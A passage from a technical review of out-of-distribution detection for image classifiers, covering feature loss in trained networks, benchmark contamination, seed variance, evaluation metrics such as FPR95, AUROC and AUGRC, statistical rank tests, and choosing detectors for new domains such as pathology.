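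They acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. The theorem also has a weakness, because zero information over the training data does not determine how a network responds to a new domain. In the example, $x_2$ never varies in training, so its mutual information with $h$ is zero for every $c$, including $c=5$, where a distance score detects every aeroplane.

Measurements suggest that the loss is partial. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and food. Most of the networks concentrated their features in about as many directions as there were classes. Even so, in 38 of 40 training splits, OOD images had more of their feature vector outside the main directions than ID images did.

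### Earlier layers and pretrained encoders

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so an earlier layer can contain information that later ones discard, but that information is hard to extract. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) applied each network's final classification step to its intermediate layers. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers clearly helped CLIP but hardly changed the results for ordinary supervised transformers.

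With ImageNet as the ID data, their method lowered the average FPR95 of MCM on a CLIP ViT-B/16 from 42.27% to 30.70%. Most of the gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.34% to 25.51%, but it rose from 37.41% to 45.58% on the scene photographs of SUN. The best combination of layers also changed with the ID dataset.

The weak result for supervised transformers may be due more to the method than to the layers, since the final classification step was trained only on the last layer's output. SAID, the method of Karmacharya and colleagues, does not reuse that step, and adding earlier layers improved its AUROC on every OOD dataset with a supervised transformer. Earlier layers also improved detection with nearest-neighbour scores, but sometimes worsened it with the relative Mahalanobis distance. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also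 reports that earlier layers are often more informative than logits, but that the benefit may depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate.

The 2026 results from Yang, Kar and colleagues show that broader pretraining can preserve much more. The table gives the Mahalanobis distance's average false-alarm rate over the eight datasets. This rate is the percentage of ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images.

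| Network | OOD images from other domains | Unseen classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with a DINOv2 teacher | 13.94 | 59.07 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30 | 68.30 |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 1.09 | 81.21 |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 detects images from the wrong domain almost perfectly, but it is poor at detecting unseen classes within the right domain. Fine-tuning it on the known classes makes it much worse at the first task and only modestly better at the second. In the teacher method, the ResNet-50 must also predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This improves results on both tasks, though flagging 59% of normal images would still make the system unusable for most purposes.

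### Detectors for a known purpose

Fang and colleagues conclude from their theorems that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different detectors. Their conclusion still allows for detectors built for narrower settings. Choosing principal components with OOD data gives a ten-point gain. Li and colleagues present this as a sign of how much ordinary detectors lack, but it also shows what an operator could gain from knowing which inputs to expect.

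Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) use two representations. A nearest-neighbour check on DINOv2 features first rejects images from other domains, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A detector on the fine-tuned classifier's features then checks the remaining images for unseen classes. A pathology laboratory could reasonably use the first step to catch misfiled photographs, but the results so far give little reason to rely on the second to catch an unfamiliar disease.

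## How to run and read a comparison of detectors

Operators who know what they need a detector for usually choose one from published results. Those results can mislead for reasons that have little to do with the detectors, such as wrong labels in the test data.

### Contaminated test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet and found that 59.5% of the images from Places showed an object from an ImageNet class, compared with 2.5% for iNaturalist. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents an industrial image dataset, describes two ways this happens. The categories may overlap, as with "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay", or an object from an ImageNet class may appear by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

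Suppose a share $c$ of an OOD dataset really shows ID classes. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $F$ of the truly OOD ones, its measured FPR95 is

$$F_{\text{measured}}=c\,a+(1-c)\,F$$

With $c=0.595$, a detector that never accepted a new class but accepted 95% of the mislabelled images would have an FPR95 of about 57%. A worse detector can also get a better score. A detector with $F=20\%$ and $a=95\%$ would have a measured FPR95 of 65%, while one with $F=40\%$ and $a=60\%$ would have 52%.

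*COSTARR* (2025), which presents a detector of that name, examined the Places images that its detector accepted and a rival, PostMax, flagged. Many clearly resembled ImageNet training images, so the benchmark had counted sensible acceptances as errors. The paper left datasets with more than 20% contamination out of its main results. Another remedy is to use NINCO, the hand-checked dataset that Bitterwolf and colleagues built.

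The ID data can be wrong too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the thousand classes. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside those classes, returned 962 to ImageNet classes and could not settle the other 980. The 655 are only 1.3% of the validation set, but FPR95 lets a detector reject just 5% of ID images, so rejecting them all would use up about a quarter of that allowance. They are also very hard as an OOD test set, and no combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried had an FPR95 below 51% on them. This is partly because they were selected from images that people had already mistaken for ImageNet classes.

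A third kind of contamination affects the data used to fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that labelled a class OOD but left its images in the fitting data, which reversed the scores.

A 2026 overlap check by De la Jara and colleagues seems to show much worse contamination. They put 25 ImageNet validation images per class into a gallery and kept the other 25 as ID queries. Using CLIP's image vectors, they found each query's highest cosine similarity to any gallery image, then did the same for 5,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The threshold that passed 95% of the ID queries also passed between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images.

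These percentages do not measure contamination, as De la Jara and colleagues point out, because an image can resemble something in ImageNet without showing an ImageNet class. At least 93.7% of the iNaturalist images passed, although the hand check found ID objects in only 2.5%. The procedure is in effect a nearest-neighbour detector, and random scores would also pass about 95% of images. The similarity check therefore shows that its score barely separates ImageNet from the four datasets. De la Jara and colleagues also verified one true duplicate, a photograph of an igloo that appears in both Places and ImageNet's validation set.

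### Seeds and other training details

Even with correct labels, a detector's results can vary widely between training runs. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed near 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27, but KNN's AUROC on SVHN varied by 50 points. KNN was the best of seven detectors in one run and the worst in another.

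They also varied other details one at a time. The table shows the gap in AUROC points between each detector's best and worst results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| What changed | Versions | KNN | Mahalanobis | Maximum logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 10 | 50 | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| Split into training and test images | 10 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Implementation of ResNet | 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
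| Data augmentation | 6 | 31 | 31 | 42 | 12 |
| Random choice of 10,000 SVHN images | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row suggests that sample size is not a major concern, since drawing different images from the same OOD source hardly changes the results. Retraining the network, however, can change them a great deal. Augmentation differs from the other changes because it also raised accuracy, from 83.64% to 94.76%.

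Fifty points is an extreme result. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.14 points over three runs for KNN's average on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Even in the seed experiment, the ranking with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data was the same in all ten runs, with energy first, maximum logit second and MSP third.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves the boundaries between classes but changes the distribution of the features, which would make feature-based detectors less stable. Their text experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because MSP varied by 36 points and the feature-based KNN by only 15 when they fine-tuned the language model BERT with eight seeds to sort news articles.

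They recommend training several networks and reporting intervals. The most useful interval is for the difference between two detectors on the same network, because a change that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect it. A 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations of the differences on each side of the mean difference with three networks, and about 0.7 with ten.

### Tuning, calibration data and the choice of network

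Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours in KNN. Choosing them using the OOD test data can give a detector a large advantage, as it did for the Mahalanobis distance in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

OpenOOD v1.5 instead tunes on images separate from the test images, but tuned detectors may still have some advantage. For ImageNet, the OOD tuning images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets. A stricter comparison would tune on one source and report results only on others.

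Detectors should also have equal access to ID data, since a shortage hurts some far more than others, as the tests of CORE showed for KNN. When methods need different resources by design, researchers should say so. De la Jara and colleagues label each of their detectors by whether it needs only class names, additional ID images or an outside vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K results come from a single public ResNet-50, so they have no standard deviation. Training the network with more seeds would provide one, but only for one training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found that changing the recipe changes how detectors rank, so a general claim about a detector requires results from networks trained in several ways.

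### Averages over datasets

Adding one easy dataset can reverse a ranking based on average AUROC. Suppose detector A has AUROCs of 80%, 78% and 76% on three hard OOD datasets, and detector B has 77%, 76% and 75%. A has the higher average, 78% to 76%. If we add a dataset of handwritten digits, on which A scores 85% and B scores 99%, B has the higher average, 81.75% to 79.75%.

| Summary | A | B | Ahead |
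|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three hard datasets | 78.0 | 76.0 | A |
| Mean of all four | 79.8 | 81.8 | B |
| Mean rank over all four | 1.25 | 1.75 | A |
| Worst case | 76 | 75 | A |
| Pooled, with 1,000 digit images | 78.4 | 77.4 | A |
| Pooled, with 26,000 digit images | 82.4 | 90.6 | B |

The mean reverses because B leads by 14 points on the digits, while A's leads on the other three datasets total only 6 points. Real gaps are similar in size. In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results, MSP leads ViM by an average of 3.9 points on the two near-OOD datasets, while ViM leads by an average of 7.5 on the three far-OOD ones. Adding one typical far-OOD dataset to the near-OOD pair would leave the detectors almost level, with MSP at 79.1% and ViM at 78.9%. Adding two would put ViM ahead.

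Mean rank limits the effect of any single dataset, but it treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 14. It also depends on which other detectors are compared. Several near-copies of one method can push a rival down many places on the datasets where they beat it slightly.

The worst case matters most to someone who cannot tolerate a failure. But it depends on a single dataset, so one contaminated test set can determine it, and adding more datasets can never improve it. In De la Jara and colleagues' audit, the worst case and the mean favoured different detectors.

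Pooling combines all the OOD images into one test set. If every dataset is compared with the same ID images, the pooled AUROC is the average of the datasets' AUROCs weighted by their number of OOD images, so the largest dataset counts most. In a pool of SSB-Hard and NINCO, SSB-Hard would supply 89% of the images. The same choice arises within NINCO, where the original paper averages each metric over classes. According to the NINCO source code in the software library pytorch-ood, computing the metric over all the images instead gives slightly different results.

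A pooled result makes sense if the pool matches the mix of inputs a system will receive. Otherwise, the results for each dataset are more informative than any summary, and readers can weight them for their own use.

### Thresholds and rare OOD inputs

A detector can have a better AUROC than another and still accept more OOD inputs at the threshold a system uses, as MSP did when compared with energy in Liu and colleagues' SVHN test. AUROC also ignores how often OOD inputs occur. If a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 80 of the OOD inputs but also flags 4,995 ID inputs, so staff must check about 62 false alarms for each correct one. In a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, as in the experiments by Szyc and colleagues, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

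In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD and the detector rejects a share $r$ of ID inputs while catching a share $t$ of OOD inputs, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)r}$$

When $\pi$ is small, $r$ must also be very small. Operators should therefore look at the share of OOD inputs caught when the system rejects 1% or 0.1% of ID inputs, not only 5%. Measuring this takes many ID images, because 0.1% of OpenOOD's 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images is only nine. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common metric, reflects the share of OOD inputs, but only in the test set.

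### Measuring failures of the whole system

Some systems abstain when they are likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. Their designers need to know how many errors remain among the inputs the system accepts. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, for ordinary classification errors, is the share of those accepted inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives a more general definition of selective risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

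AURC gives a lot of weight to a few confident mistakes, because at low coverage it divides them by very few accepted inputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which divides the number of errors among accepted inputs by the total number of inputs.

AURC and AUGRC can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, system X makes ten predictions and gets only the most confident one wrong, while system Y also makes ten and gets the fourth, fifth and sixth most confident wrong. Averaged over the ten possible cut-offs, selective risk is 0.29 for X and 0.26 for Y, so Y ranks better on AURC. Generalised risk, averaged the same way, is 0.10 for X and 0.18 for Y, so X ranks better on AUGRC. X also lets through fewer errors at every coverage of 50% or more.

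AUGRC also has a simple formula:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Here acc is accuracy, and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher score than an incorrect one. A classifier with 80% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.036. One with 90% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 80% has a lower, and therefore better, AUGRC of 0.023. AUGRC is therefore useful for comparing whole systems, where a better classifier can make up for a worse score.

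AUGRC adds less to a comparison of detectors on one classifier. Accuracy is then fixed, so AUGRC ranks the detectors in the same order as $\text{AUROC}_f$. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier remove misclassified ID images from their OOD tests and count every OOD image as an error, so their $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the ordinary OOD AUROC.

AUGRC values from different test sets are also hard to compare. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the best value that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report without random dropout at test time is about 0.287 on SVHN and 0.088 on Textures. SVHN has many more images than Textures, and the formula's last term grows with the share of OOD images, so the gap does not mean that SVHN is three times as hard.

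None of these failure measures suits a system that must handle new classes differently from ordinary mistakes. A laboratory might send an unfamiliar tissue to a specialist but repeat a blurred scan, and a single count of errors would not separate the two cases.

### Testing differences in rank

With 20 detectors there are 190 pairs to compare. If no detector were truly better than another, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten false discoveries on average.

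Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first apply a Friedman test, which asks whether the detectors differ at all. They rank the detectors separately within each block, where a block is one combination of ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and metric. For $n$ blocks and $k$ detectors with mean ranks $\bar R_j$, the usual statistic, ignoring ties, is

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

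If all $k$ detectors were equally good, every mean rank would be close to $(k+1)/2$ and the statistic would be small. A large value justifies testing the pairs, here with Conover's test and Holm's correction. For 190 pairs, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The results then define a graph that connects any two detectors the tests cannot separate. A clique is a group in which every detector is connected to every other, and the top clique replaces a single winner. Cliques can overlap, because the tests may separate A from C without separating A from B or B from C.

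Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that the method assumes comparable, complete blocks and that a different pairwise test could group the detectors differently. Some of their blocks are also closely related. AURC and AUGRC are computed from the same scores, and two of the OOD datasets are a cropped and a resized version of LSUN. Counting related blocks as separate evidence can make p-values too small. Rank tests also don't measure the size of a difference, and failing to separate two detectors does not prove that they are equally good.

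### Choosing a detector for an unfamiliar domain

Even a well-run comparison may not apply to a new domain. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors on one unmodified CLIP model, first with natural images and then with microscope images of tissue. In the tissue tests, five tissue types were the ID classes and three others were OOD. The table gives AUROCs (%) for four of the detectors. MSP and energy used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features.

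| Test | MSP | Energy | MCM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 against iNaturalist | 87.9 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 93.1 |
| ImageNet-100 against Textures | 94.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| Colorectal tissue (NCT-CRC) | 29.9 | 43.6 | 31.2 | 79.6 |
| Colorectal tissue, other patients and scanners | 34.9 | 67.7 | 37.2 | 70.8 |
| Gastric tissue | 40.5 | 51.4 | 39.9 | 53.5 |

MCM ranks almost all pairs correctly on iNaturalist but gets more than two thirds of them wrong on NCT-CRC. Energy does better than the Mahalanobis distance on all four natural-image tests and worse on all three tissue tests.

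SABRE tries to find out which detectors to trust. One language model chooses up to three detectors for each image, a second summarises their results, and a third handles reliability. The reliability weights come from a small labelled sample of ID and OOD images from the new domain. A detector with an AUROC of $A$ on that sample gets the weight

$$w=\max(0,\,2A-1)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets zero. The final score is a weighted average of the detectors' percentiles.

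On NCT-CRC, SABRE reached 76.3% with its weights and 51.8% without them. The language models' choice of detectors contributed little to detection, since random choices with the same weights reached 76.6%. Running all nine detectors gave 78.7% with weights and 68.6% without. Selecting detectors mainly reduced computation, from nine detector calls per image to 2.6.

The best single detector scored 79.9%, higher than any of these combinations. Wisell and Sekeh say that a deployed system cannot identify that detector in advance, but the labelled sample could be used to identify it. They don't report how well picking the detector with the highest AUROC on the sample would work. Even a rough sample would probably be enough to pick a good detector, because five of the nine, all based on feature density, scored between 75% and 80% in the initial NCT-CRC tests, and the other four scored below 50%.

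The labelled sample can be small. SABRE reached 78.1% with 50 images, and the results for 100 to 250 images ranged from 72.0% to 76.3% with no upward trend. No weighting can help if every detector is weak, as on the gastric tissue, where none of the nine exceeded 54.2%. On NCT-CRC, a better encoder helped more than selection did. The best single detector there reached 93.6% with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions.

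SABRE's labelled sample contains the same three OOD tissue types as the test, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown shift. It is close to ordinary validation on expected shifts, in which an operator collects examples of likely problems and tests the detectors on them. A pathology laboratory might collect tissue from other organs, slides from another scanner and photographs filed by mistake.

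OOD examples for the comparison can come from a labelled sample of the deployed system's inputs or from shifts the operator expects. The labelled sample contains the OOD inputs the system actually receives, but if one input in a thousand is OOD, finding 25 examples means checking about 25,000 inputs. Examples of expected shifts are available before deployment but may omit the shift that matters. An operator could start with the detector whose worst result on the expected shifts is best, then check the choice as real OOD inputs accumulate. Withholding each expected shift in turn during selection, then testing the chosen detector on it, would show how well the choice carries over to a shift that nobody planned for.

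### What a comparison should state

- Which inputs the detector should flag, including whether a changed image of a known class counts.
- The size and source of each dataset, and how the researchers checked for wrong labels on both the ID and OOD sides.
- The network, its training recipe and pretraining data, and the number of independent training runs.
- The ID images, OOD images and outside vocabulary that each detector used, including any used for tuning.
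- The result for every OOD dataset, with intervals for differences between detectors, before any average.
- The share of OOD inputs caught at a rejection rate the system can afford, and the number of false alarms at a realistic OOD rate.
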